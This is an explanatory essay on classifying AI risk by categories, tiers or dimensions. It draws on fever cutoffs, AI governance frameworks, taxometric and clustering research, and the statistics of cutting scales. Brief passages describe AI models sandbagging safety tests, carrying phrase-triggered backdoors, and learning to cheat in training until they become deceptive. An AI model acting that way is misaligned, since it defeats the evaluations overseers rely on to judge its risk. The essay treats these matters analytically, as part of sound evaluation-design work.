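# Categories or dimensions for classifying the risk and safety of AI systems

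## What categories, tiers and dimensions are, and where AI policy uses them

Governments and AI companies classify AI by risk to decide which rules or precautions apply. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels to describe the protections around its models, and OpenAI rates a model "High" or "Critical" once it can do certain dangerous things. These labels are all categories, which a case either falls into or doesn't. But many of the properties behind them, such as skill at finding software flaws or freedom from human supervision, seem to come in degrees. Psychiatrists and statisticians have long argued over when it makes sense to divide such a scale into groups, and their arguments also apply to AI.

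### Three questions about a fever

Body temperature is a scale that people turn into a category. A thermometer gives a reading in degrees, and a doctor or parent converts it into "fever" or "no fever". The usual cutoff is 38.0 °C, but 38.3 °C may be more widely accepted in intensive care, according to *Body temperature abnormalities in non-neurological critically ill patients*. *Fever phobia* surveyed 621 people looking after children at a Chinese hospital. Half put the cutoff at 38 °C, about 40 percent at 37.5 °C and a tenth at 37 °C.

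Nothing suggests that the 38.0 °C threshold for fever marks a natural break, where the body passes from one state into another. Harding, Pompei and colleagues (2020), in *Fever Incidence Is Much Lower in the Morning than the Evening*, found the threshold's origin unclear, though in their data from a Boston emergency department it equals the average plus two standard deviations, a common convention for "abnormal". *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* calls single-value definitions "necessarily arbitrary", because people differ, temperature changes over the day and the reading depends on where one puts the thermometer. An infection may well be either present or absent, but in that case the break lies in the cause, and the temperature reading is only a rough guide to it.

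Recording only whether a patient has a fever discards information that the temperature reading contains. Patients at 36.5 °C and 37.9 °C get the same label, and so do patients at 38.0 °C and 40.5 °C. The label also ignores the time of day. Among the 93,225 Boston readings, Harding and colleagues found that 1.6 percent were at or above the line between seven and nine in the morning and 4.1 percent in the same hours of the evening, probably because body temperature follows a daily cycle. Normal temperature also varies from person to person. In *One size does not fit all*, Diamond, Lye and colleagues (2021) took the temperature of 96 adults fourteen times over two weeks and found personal averages from 35.2 °C to 37.4 °C. At 37.9 °C, the person with the lowest average would be 2.7 degrees above normal and still have no fever by the usual definition, while the person with the highest would reach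 the line after a rise of 0.6 degrees. A doctor can correct for these differences with the reading, the hour and the patient's usual temperature, but not with the label alone.

The remaining question is whether a decision to act has to be all or nothing. When patients with neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, run a temperature, doctors have to treat them before the cause is known. The doctors either start the drugs or do not. *Personalized Cutoffs for the Diagnosis of Neutropenic Fever* questioned the common temperature cutoff, but the alternative it examined was also a cutoff, set at two standard deviations above each patient's own baseline.

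Even when cases don't fall into distinct kinds, a decision about them may still need a cutoff. Banks score borrowers on a continuous scale, then approve or refuse them, and *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes how banks move the approval line with the economic climate and their appetite for risk. They can use this line without believing that it separates two kinds of people. Conversely, a doctor must choose whether to treat a patient, but that is no evidence that patients come in two kinds. Many actions also allow degrees. A nurse can check a patient more often as the patient's temperature rises, without using a threshold. In AI, releasing a model is close to all or nothing, while a company can make its monitoring of that model as heavy or as light as it likes.

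### The basic terms

A natural type, or taxon, is a group whose members differ in kind from everything outside it, so the boundary exists whether or not anyone draws it. If some language models had a stable tendency to deceive their developers and all the others had none, deceptive models would form a natural type. A dimension is a property that systems have to different degrees, with no natural break. Hacking skill seems to be a dimension, since models might succeed in 20, 45 or 70 percent of a set of practice break-ins. A cut-point is the value on a dimension where one category ends and the next begins, such as success in half of those break-ins.

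Tiers are ordered categories, each with its own obligations or safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI sets these levels separately for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity and for AI that speeds up AI research, so one model can be High in biology and below High elsewhere. Together, these levels form a profile, which is a set of results that are not combined into one label. OpenAI's profile is coarse because it uses tiers rather than scores.

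Reliability and validity describe the quality of a measurement. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hacking test that gives twenty models the same ranking and spacing on Monday and on Friday has a reliability near 1. Validity is how far a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. One threat to validity is what OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in a safety test than under real conditions. If a model hid its ability every time, its scores would be consistently low, so they would be reliable but not valid.

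The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a very large pool of tasks, and testers draw 100 of them at random. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 5 percentage points. If a higher tier begins at 65 percent, the model will reach it by chance in a little more than one draw in six. Anthropic allowed for such error when it placed its model Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above the earlier trend on a capability index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks. The company described the gap as "within error bars" in a statement that appears in *Over eight months of progress in two*.

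A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The usual proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept that laws need proxies but think training compute is becoming a worse one. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. A California bill from the same year that set a compute threshold would almost certainly not have covered it.

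### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems for governance and found three basic designs. They judged each by whether it fits its purpose (catching neither too many cases nor too few), whether non-experts can apply it, and whether it stays usable as the technology changes.

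The Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether the rules apply to a system. One example is a 2020 standard from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, which covers computer systems that are at least partly autonomous and that adapt to their context. The standard excludes software that arranges information for a human reader by fixed rules. Staff can remember a test like this and apply it quickly. But autonomy and adaptation are both matters of degree, so any cutoff will tend to include harmless systems or miss risky ones. A broader definition catches more of the dangerous systems but creates paperwork for everyone else.

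In the Ladder model, rules become stricter as the potential for harm rises. The German Data Ethics Commission, a body of government advisers, proposed a version with five levels. Systems at the lowest level have negligible potential for harm and need no special measures. The requirements at higher levels include transparency duties, approval before use and a live interface through which regulators can monitor the system. Systems at the top level are fully or partially banned. A system's level depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm. Companies already assess risk in a similar way, and new techniques don't make the levels obsolete because they aren't tied to particular technologies. But someone has to assess each case in advance, usually without knowing the probabilities, and a manager who wants a project to go ahead has a motive to rate its risk low.

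The Matrix describes a system along several lines at once. A framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses four: the context of use, the data, the model, and the task with its output. This allows finer distinctions. For example, healthcare counts as a critical sector, but a hospital's time-tracking software need not be critical, and a Matrix can record both facts. However, it takes a lot of staff time, its headings overlap and influence one another, and its lists of techniques go out of date. Several of the OECD's entries are also categories, such as expert or non-expert user and structured or unstructured data, so a Matrix is not quite the same as a set of dimensions.

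Mökander and colleagues treat a Switch as a Ladder with two rungs and a Ladder as a Matrix with one line, and they expect organisations to combine these designs. The draft EU AI Act, for example, used a broad Switch to determine what counted as an AI system and then a Ladder to set the duties.

They based their ratings on argument and example. They did not test whether two people would put the same system on the same rung, which is an important test for any claim that a scheme is clear. They also credit the Ladder with stability, but not every ladder is guaranteed to be stable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the AI Safety Levels, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The review acknowledges that the natural world has "messy and continuous boundaries" and says that the Ladder is not meant to find hard thresholds between levels of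 risk. It argues for categories because they help people make decisions.

### Systems, uses and developers

A classification must also specify what it classifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish rules that apply to AI models, to uses of AI, and to the companies that develop the most advanced systems.

The EU AI Act's best-known categories classify uses. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes the original proposal as a framework organised around a system's intended purpose. An example from Engin and Hand shows the reason for this choice: the same language model may summarise articles for one customer and support clinical decisions for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users then bear the cost of compliance, which deters some of them from adopting AI and so burdens developers anyway.

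Compute thresholds classify models by how much computation was used to train them. The AI Act's second scheme uses one for what it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses that term alongside "dual-use foundation models", the term in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. The difficulty with these thresholds is that a model's abilities depend on more than its training. Developers also connect models to other software and let them compute for longer before they answer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model often does better with more time.

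Revenue cut-points classify companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses one alongside a compute cut-point to identify large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for a similar trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. It would let regulators examine conduct that is not a property of any model, such as how a firm guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. Spending is also a proxy, however, and a spending threshold would miss a small firm with a cheap and dangerous method. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, with costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If few firms spend just less than this group, a legislator could misplace the threshold by a wide margin and still cover the same companies.

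The companies' own schemes mostly start from what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other developers have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the capability threshold as one of the parts these schemes share. It is a described ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's High and Critical levels therefore classify systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level in September 2026, for its hacking ability. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on the compute cut-points in law, so the company uses two sets of criteria.

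Anthropic's AI Safety Levels don't fit neatly into categories, tiers or dimensions. Anthropic first used them to label both models and the protections around them. Since October 2024 it has used them only for the protections, and its current policy uses them for safeguards already in place. The policy no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future levels, an approach Anthropic dropped as "overly rigid".

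The two companies' documents differ somewhat in how they describe the structure of risk levels. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". OpenAI defines its High level by a large increase in existing dangers, and its Critical level by "a qualitatively new threat vector", a danger without ready precedent. OpenAI's two levels differ in the kind of harm, which doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. Even if models improved smoothly from one release to the next, one of them would still be the first to make a new sort of attack possible.

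## Taxometric and clustering studies of whether natural types exist

Data can sometimes show whether a set of labels matches a real division. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, began developing methods for this in the 1960s because he suspected that people prone to schizophrenia form a distinct group. In *Bootstraps taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) treated classification as an empirical question and "not a matter of convention or preference". Researchers have since applied his methods, known as taxometrics, to hundreds of samples of people, and others have looked for types with clustering algorithms. This evidence bears on AI only indirectly, but it shows how easily a method can produce types that don't exist.

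### How taxometric analysis works

A hidden group can be detected from the way measurements relate to one another. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates this with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. Men tend to be taller, and women tend to score higher on the other two measures. The researcher knows each person's three measurements but not their sex.

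The best-known procedure, MAXCOV (maximum covariance), sorts everyone by height and cuts the sample into ten slices. Within each slice, the researcher calculates the covariance of voice pitch and sensitivity, which is positive if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and zero if the two are unrelated. The shortest slice holds mostly women and the tallest mostly men. The two measures are unrelated within each sex, so the covariance in both slices is near zero. The middle slices mix the sexes, and the covariance there is positive because the women score high on both measures and the men score low on both. The covariance therefore rises to a peak and falls again from the shortest slice to the tallest.

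If a share *p* of a slice belongs to one group, and the two measures are unrelated within each group, the covariance, which is the height of the curve, is *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*₁ × *D*₂, where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the gaps between the groups' averages on the two measures. With gaps of 2 units each, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 4, or 0.19, in a slice with 5 percent men, and 1 in an evenly mixed slice. If people differed only in degree, no slice would be more mixed than another and the curve would stay roughly flat. The position of the peak depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In a sample with 10 percent men, it would appear in the ninth or tenth slice, where the numbers of men and women are closest to equal.

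Meehl wanted several procedures to agree before anyone drew a conclusion. MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut) moves a cut-point up one measure and plots the difference between the average scores on a second measure for cases above and below the cut. If there are two groups, the difference peaks near the cut-point that best separates them. L-Mode combines all the measures into one score and tests whether the distribution of scores has one peak or two.

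Skewed data can look like evidence of a small hidden group. Suppose most people report few symptoms and a handful report many. In the lower slices, everyone's answers are close to zero, so their covariance is small. In the upper slices, answers vary more and the covariance grows, so the curve rises to the right as it would with a small hidden group.

In 2007 Ruscio and two co-authors introduced a check for this. A computer generates two kinds of artificial data that match the real sample in size, score distributions and correlations. One kind contains two groups and the other contains only dimensions. The researcher runs both through the same procedure and measures how far the real curve lies from each. The comparison curve fit index then combines the two distances, according to Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*:

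index = distance from dimensional curve ÷ (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

Each distance is the square root of the average squared gap between the two curves' points. If the real curve lies 0.02 from the dimensional curve and 0.06 from the categorical one, the index is 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25, which supports a dimension. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match to the categorical data, and researchers usually treat 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous. In one set of simulations, the index was correct 98.0 percent of the time with a single cutoff of 0.50. Excluding the ambiguous 5.2 percent of results raised this to 99.4 percent. In their own simulations, Ruscio and colleagues used samples of 300 to 1,000 cases, with 10 to 50 percent of cases in the hidden group, so researchers should not expect such accuracy for small samples or very rare groups.

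### What taxometric studies of people found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from 183 articles that reported the index. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a category and 24 were ambiguous. Dimensional findings therefore outnumbered categorical ones by about 4.5 to one, or five to one if the ambiguous findings count as dimensional. The overall estimate of the index was 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

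The results varied by subject. The table covers the twelve domains, out of seventeen, with more than ten findings.

| Domain | Findings | Categorical findings | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal personality | 52 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Anxiety disorders | 44 | 1 | 0.334 |
| Personality disorders (except schizotypy) | 35 | 1 | 0.299 |
| Sexuality | 28 | 6 | 0.422 |
| Mood disorders | 25 | 5 | 0.392 |
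| Substance use disorders | 19 | 8 | 0.493 |
| Childhood disorders | 15 | 6 | 0.504 |
| Other externalising disorders (such as problem gambling) | 15 | 4 | 0.420 |
| Other individual differences | 13 | 4 | 0.441 |
| Miscellaneous, mostly not psychological | 13 | 7 | 0.513 |
| Eating disorders | 12 | 5 | 0.496 |
| Schizotypy | 11 | 1 | 0.392 |

No domain as a whole showed clear support for categories, and mental disorders were not significantly more categorical than normal variation. Haslam and colleagues then looked for single conditions where most findings were categorical and different research groups had replicated the result. Six psychological candidates met both criteria: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. The support is thin, since most had only one replication and only four of the seven findings on pedophilia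 were categorical. Biological sex also met the criteria, which is reassuring because a useful method should detect it.

The method might still miss small groups, since a survey of the general public includes few people with any given disorder. Haslam and colleagues checked this by comparing community samples with clinical ones, where the disorders are much more common. If the method had been missing categories because cases were rare, the clinical samples should have scored higher on the index. Their average for mental disorders was 0.401, compared with 0.410 in the community samples.

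Older studies found many more types. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, reviewed 311 findings and counted 38.9 percent as categorical. Such findings were much rarer in newer and methodologically stronger studies, and after statistical adjustment Haslam and colleagues estimated the true share at 14 percent. In the 2020 data, 57.8 percent of findings made without the index were categorical, compared with 16.7 percent of those made with it. The gap was wider in 102 articles on personality alone, where 60 of 92 findings without simulated comparison data favored categories, compared with only 4 of 102 findings with such data, two of which concerned sexual orientation.

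Schizotypy, a cluster of traits that includes magical thinking and a lack of pleasure in company, was Meehl's original candidate for a natural type. Haslam and colleagues counted 29 categorical findings out of 33 in studies that did not use the index, compared with one out of 11 in studies that did.

Early studies leaned towards types partly because researchers judged the curves by eye, and someone who hoped for a peak could usually find one. Researchers also compared their results with textbook curves from ideal, bell-shaped data, although real symptom scores are often skewed, and they had many choices about which measures and procedures to report. Sampling could also cause errors. If a study combines hospital patients with healthy students and leaves out everyone in between, recruitment creates the gap between the groups. Haslam and colleagues coded for such samples but found no clear effect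 on the index.

A clinic can still use categories after a study finds a dimension rather than distinct types, just as banks use a cutoff for approval. The clinic loses only the argument that its cutoff sits at a natural boundary.

### Why clustering finds groups in smooth data

Clustering algorithms sort cases into groups by similarity. Latent class analysis uses a statistical model that assumes a number of hidden groups and estimates each case's probability of belonging to each one. The researcher tries different numbers of groups and keeps the best fit. The resulting classes can describe the data well without being natural types. If cases actually vary along a single continuous scale, the best fit may still be three or four classes, such as low, medium and high severity.

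The most prominent recent attempt to find personality types used this general approach. In 2018 Gerlach and three co-authors analysed questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people in four datasets, with scores for each person on five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a distribution as a sum of bell-shaped components. Because standard clustering yields many spurious groups, they kept a component only if people were packed more densely at its centre than one would expect if the five traits were independent. Four components met this criterion, and the researchers presented them as personality types.

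Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, showed that its procedure can find clusters in data that contain no groups. They generated artificial data on two traits from a single skewed distribution. The model fits data with symmetrical bell curves, so reproducing the skew took several of them, and the best fit used seven. Three of the seven passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". The test can rule out that the traits are independent, but traits can depend on one another without forming groups.

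Another reanalysis, by Freudenstein and colleagues in 2019, found that only 42 percent of people in one of the original datasets belonged to any of the four types. The figure in Katahira and colleagues' artificial data was similar, at 45.5 percent, as expected if the clusters mark the edges of a skewed distribution rather than dense regions containing most people. The match is suggestive, but Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much skew affected the original result and left the question open.

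In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach's team maintained that their computational results remain valid and pointed out that Freudenstein and colleagues agreed that the analysis had revealed four meaningful types. Both sides worried about premature use of the types in personality assessment. The critics advised practitioners to keep using dimensions, according to Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour*. In *On “New” Personality Types*, Ones and Wiernik (2019) saw no compelling evidence against the consensus that personality consists of continuous dimensions. They suggested that test publishers who find similar clusters should check whether membership predicts anything relevant to work. This test is sensible, but a cluster could pass it simply because its members score high on a useful trait.

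Other large studies have produced different numbers of types. *Personality types revisited* lists samples of more than 1,000 people in which researchers preferred three, four or five clusters. One team found three in Germany and four in Australia. Two of Gerlach's four types had trait profiles that no earlier study had reported. *The Replicability and Utility of Three Personality Types* tested an older three-type scheme in four adult samples and clearly reproduced it in one, by one standard of comparison. A huge sample doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the estimated shape of the distribution more precise, and fitting a skewed distribution more precisely may take even more bell curves.

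### What a test of AI systems would need

For a taxometric study, Ruscio and Wang (2022) recommend in *Taxometric Analysis* a sample of at least 300 cases. The suspected group should contain at least 50 cases and make up at least a tenth of the sample. Each measure should have at least four ordered values, and its average in the suspected group should differ from its average in the remaining cases by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Within each of these two groups, the measures should correlate at no more than about 0.30. A dataset that misses one of these targets can sometimes still be suitable if it is strong on the others.

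Collecting 300 independent cases is harder than the number of released AI models suggests. Many models are versions of the same base model with different further training, and even competing developers train on overlapping web text and use similar methods. When survey statisticians estimate an average from related cases, they roughly correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per family and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same family. If a researcher collects 300 models, 20 from each of 15 families, and models in the same family correlate at 0.5, the sample is equivalent to about 29 independent models.

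Model families also create clusters. If twenty descendants of one model share a quirk, such as refusing chemistry questions, a clustering program will probably group them. The cluster would be real, but it would reflect ancestry and might be unrelated to risk.

Repeated tests of one model make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* gave two personality questionnaires to four language models 15 times each, or 60 runs per questionnaire. The models' profiles differed significantly, and the differences were large compared with the variation among repeated runs. Sixty runs may be enough to compare those four models, but for a claim about types of model the sample size is four. Running each model 75 times would nominally satisfy the 300-case rule, but the analysis might well find four "types" that were just the four models.

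Psychologists have used taxometrics on things other than people, including flashbulb memories and types of relationship. A researcher could similarly make the conversation the unit of analysis and ask whether a model's answers fall into kinds, such as honest and deceptive. The results would apply to episodes of behaviour, so they would not show that some models are deceptive and others are not.

The most dangerous group is also the smallest. OpenAI's first Critical model is only a few months old, so a sample with 50 such models is a long way off. Pooling older and newer models would add cases but could also create false gaps, because developers improve a model for months between releases and outsiders never see the versions in between. Evaluators who test the newest large models alongside cheap small ones would also leave out the middle of the range, much like the study that combines patients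 with healthy students.

Good measures are also hard to find. A pass-or-fail safety test has only two values. If benchmark scores rise with general ability, they will correlate strongly even within a group and exceed the 0.30 limit. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would look like a member of the wrong group. Taxometric analysis tests whether data fit two groups or one or more dimensions, so even an ideal dataset could not validate a four-level scheme in a single analysis.

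### Where AI systems may differ in kind

Findings about people are a weak guide to how often AI systems fall into distinct types. Ruscio and Wang explain that dimensions tend to arise when many separate influences add up, while categories require a specific cause, a threshold or an interaction between causes. Human personality fits the description of a dimension well, but AI systems are artefacts, and a few people's decisions can give one model a property that another lacks entirely.

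Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is probably the clearest example. Once a developer has published them, anyone can copy them and remove safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. With closed weights, users reach the model only through a service that the company can monitor or shut down. Some arrangements fall in between, such as sharing weights with selected researchers, but a file that anyone can download differs in kind from one that nobody outside the company has. A backdoor, a hidden instruction trained into a model and triggered by a particular phrase, is another example, because the model either had that training or did not.

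Learning might also produce types. Most of the candidate types in the 2020 meta-analysis involve specific behaviours, such as drinking and gambling, and Haslam and colleagues speculate that distinct learning histories can divide people into categories. Similarly, a model could find a way to cheat in training, and the reward could then strengthen that habit until it dominated the model's behaviour. This could plausibly produce a natural type of deceptive model, though a partial or occasional habit seems just as possible.

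Abilities that appear to be either present or absent are weaker evidence for natural types. Suppose a cyberattack requires ten successful steps, and each version of a model has the same chance of success at every step. A version that succeeds at 80 percent per step completes the attack about 11 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a version at 95 percent per step and 90 percent for one at 99 percent. An evaluator who tried the attack only a few times with each version might record the ability as missing from the first and present in the last, even though the underlying skill had improved smoothly. A steep rise can still matter a great deal for safety and may be a good reason to put a cut-point there, but it does not by itself make the models on either side different in kind.

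Even a true difference in kind does not necessarily separate safe systems from dangerous ones. A small model with open weights may be harmless while a powerful closed model may not be, so assessing risk requires considering both a model's type and what it can do. Whether a model has open weights is also easy to establish without taxometrics, because anyone can check whether the weights are available for download. Statistical tests would be most useful for hidden tendencies such as deception. Unlike psychologists, AI researchers could train several hundred small models from scratch, vary the data and rewards, and see whether the tendency appears in degrees or all at once. The results might not hold for the largest models, which cost too much to train in such numbers.

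## Statistical theory of what is lost when a scale is cut

If a hazard varies along a dimension, sorting systems into tiers discards part of the measurement. Statisticians can calculate the loss if they make assumptions about how the scores are distributed. It depends heavily on the number and position of the cut-points.

### How one cut weakens a correlation

Suppose evaluators give many AI systems a hazard score, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The score has a correlation *r* with an outcome, such as the damage each system later causes. The square of *r* is the explained variance, the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for. If *r* is 0.5, the score accounts for 25 percent of the variation.

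Now the evaluators replace the score with a label, which is 1 for systems above a cut-point and 0 for the rest. The new correlation follows in four steps:

1. Put the score and the outcome on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome then equals *r* times the score, plus variation unrelated to the score.
2. Let *p* be the share of systems above the cut-point *z*, and φ(*z*) the height of the normal curve there. The average score of the systems above the cut is φ(*z*)/*p*.
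3. The covariance of the label and the score is the share above the cut times their average score, which is simply φ(*z*). The covariance of the label and the outcome is therefore *r* × φ(*z*).
4. To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by both standard deviations. The outcome's is 1 and the label's is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

correlation after the cut = *r* × φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

At the median, φ(*z*) is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the correlation shrinks to 0.80 of its original size. The loss grows as the cut-point moves away from the median. Squaring the factor gives the share of the explained variance that the label keeps. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, used the formula to warn psychologists against splitting their scales in two.

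| Share of systems above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
| 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% |

Cohen also expressed the loss as a reduction in sample size. With a true correlation of 0.30, splitting 80 cases at the average gives the same chance of detecting the relationship as keeping the full scores of only 50. If the cut is one standard deviation from the average, the equivalent number falls to 35.

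MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, illustrated this with 50 simulated cases. The full scores correlated at 0.30 with the outcome, which was statistically significant. When they split the scores at the median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. When they split the outcome as well, it fell to 0.06. That last drop was much larger than theory predicts, partly because the sample was small.

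Splitting a noisy scale into high and low makes it less reliable, because the split adds a rounding error to the existing measurement error. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and found that a measure's reliability fell from 0.90 to between 0.57 and 0.72 after a median split, depending on how they defined the true score. This result counts against a common defence of labels, which holds that a crude measurement deserves only a crude scale because a test too noisy to separate a 61 from a 64 may still tell high from low.

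These figures all assume a normal distribution. Cohen thought that the factors for real data might be 1 to 15 percent higher, but a strongly skewed scale can give quite different results. An exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, may be closer to the pattern of AI hazards if most systems are nearly harmless. A median split of such a scale keeps only 48 percent of the information, according to a result cited in *Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006). By the same arithmetic, a label for the top tenth keeps 59 percent, compared with 34 percent under the normal curve, so a rare top tier loses much less information when the hazard has a long tail.

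### False effects from cutting two scores

Cutting a single score into categories usually makes its relationship with another variable look weaker. When two scores are correlated, cutting both can also make a relationship appear where none exists.

MacCallum and colleagues built a sample of 100 cases in which two predictors correlated at 0.50. An analysis of the full scores gave the first predictor a weight of 0.70 and the second a weight of zero, so the second added nothing once the first was known. When they split both predictors at the median and repeated the analysis, the second had a statistically significant effect, and the explained variance fell from 50 to 40 percent.

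Suppose hacking skill causes damage and autonomy does not, but skilled systems also tend to be autonomous. Systems labelled "low skill" still differ in skill, and the more autonomous ones are usually a little more skilled, so they do more damage. An analyst who sees only the skill labels will attribute the extra damage to autonomy. More data won't correct the error, because it is a bias rather than random noise. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, found that cutting just one of the two predictors can inflate an effect. This is a problem for anyone who studies risk with a tiered profile such as OpenAI's.

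Royston and colleagues found the reverse error in a real trial, where a crude label hid an effect. The trial compared the drug azathioprine with a placebo in 207 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. By chance, the two groups differed slightly in bilirubin, a blood pigment that strongly predicts survival in these patients, so a fair comparison had to adjust for it. When bilirubin was split at the median, the adjusted death rate on the drug was 0.76 times the rate on placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adjustments that used the full bilirubin scale gave ratios between 0.58 and 0.61, which were significant. Four bilirubin groups gave 0.67 and eight gave 0.58, so eight groups did about as well as the full scale.

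### Why several tiers lose less than one line

D. R. Cox (1957) asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal curve. This is the same problem as choosing the best cut-points for a set of tiers. For each number of groups, the best cut-points make the cases within a group as similar as possible. If an analyst then gives every case its group's average score, the share of the variance that remains is also the share of the explained variance that the tiers keep. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, calculated the losses, which imply the following shares.

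| Number of groups | Variance kept with the best cut-points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 94% |

Cutting a scale into three groups instead of two recovers almost half of what the single cut loses, while going from five groups to six adds only about two percentage points. The standard objection to cutting scales therefore applies mostly to cutting them in two. *Beyond the median split*, a post on a statistics blog, makes a similar case for three groups but still treats the continuous score as better.

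These figures assume well-placed lines. The best three groups hold 27, 46 and 27 percent of cases, but a safety scheme is more likely to put most systems in a bottom tier and reserve the others for a few dangerous ones. If four tiers hold 90, 7, 2 and 1 percent of systems, they keep about 36 percent of the variance under a normal curve, compared with 88 percent for the best four. A single line below the top tenth would keep 34 percent, so the two extra lines add almost nothing by this measure. Under an exponential distribution, the same four tiers would keep about 67 percent.

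But variance is a poor measure of what a regulator needs. It counts a difference between two harmless systems as heavily as an equal difference between two dangerous ones. A scheme that deliberately ignores differences among harmless systems may lose much of the variance and still preserve the distinctions that affect decisions. Lost variance is a stronger objection to using tiers for research or forecasting, where differences anywhere on the scale can be informative.

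### Error near a cut-point

Even the best-placed cut-point has systems close to it, and their labels depend on chance. Let *x* be a system's measured score, *c* the cut-point and *s* the standard error. The chance that the system's true value lies above the cut is roughly

Φ((*x* − *c*) / *s*)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Only the distance from the cut matters, counted in standard errors.

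In an invented hazard score with a standard error of 4, the "high" tier begins at 60. A system that scores 61 has about a 60 percent chance of truly belonging in that tier. The chance is 84 percent for a system that scores 64, one standard error above the cutoff, and more than 99 percent for one that scores 70, but all three get the same label. A system that scores 56 gets the lower label despite a 16 percent chance that its true value is above 60.

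The formula assumes that errors follow a normal curve and that their typical size is known and is the same near the cut-point as elsewhere. It also assumes that the test has no bias, which would be false for a model that sandbags. It treats all true values as about equally plausible before the test, which is often wrong because high scores are rare and some of them are due to luck.

Suppose the evaluators know that true hazard values average 50, with a standard deviation of 8. The test's reliability is then 0.80, and the best estimate of each system's true value is its score moved a fifth of the way towards 50, which changes the chances considerably.

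| Measured score | Standard errors above the cut | Chance of truly being above 60, from the score alone | Chance after allowing for typical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.25 | 60% | 37% |
| 64 | 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 70 | 2.5 | 99% | 95% |

The system at 61 is now more likely to belong below the line than above. But this correction requires a sensible comparison group. If newer models are more dangerous than older ones, pulling a new model's score towards the old average will understate its risk.

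An evaluator can respond by restricting some systems that score below the line. If missing a dangerous system would be nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, it is better to restrict a system whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in ten. Using the score alone, that means restricting any system that scores above about 55, although the tier begins at 60. This safety margin depends on the standard error, so it should shrink as the test improves. Someone still has to judge how bad each kind of error would be, because statistics cannot determine that.

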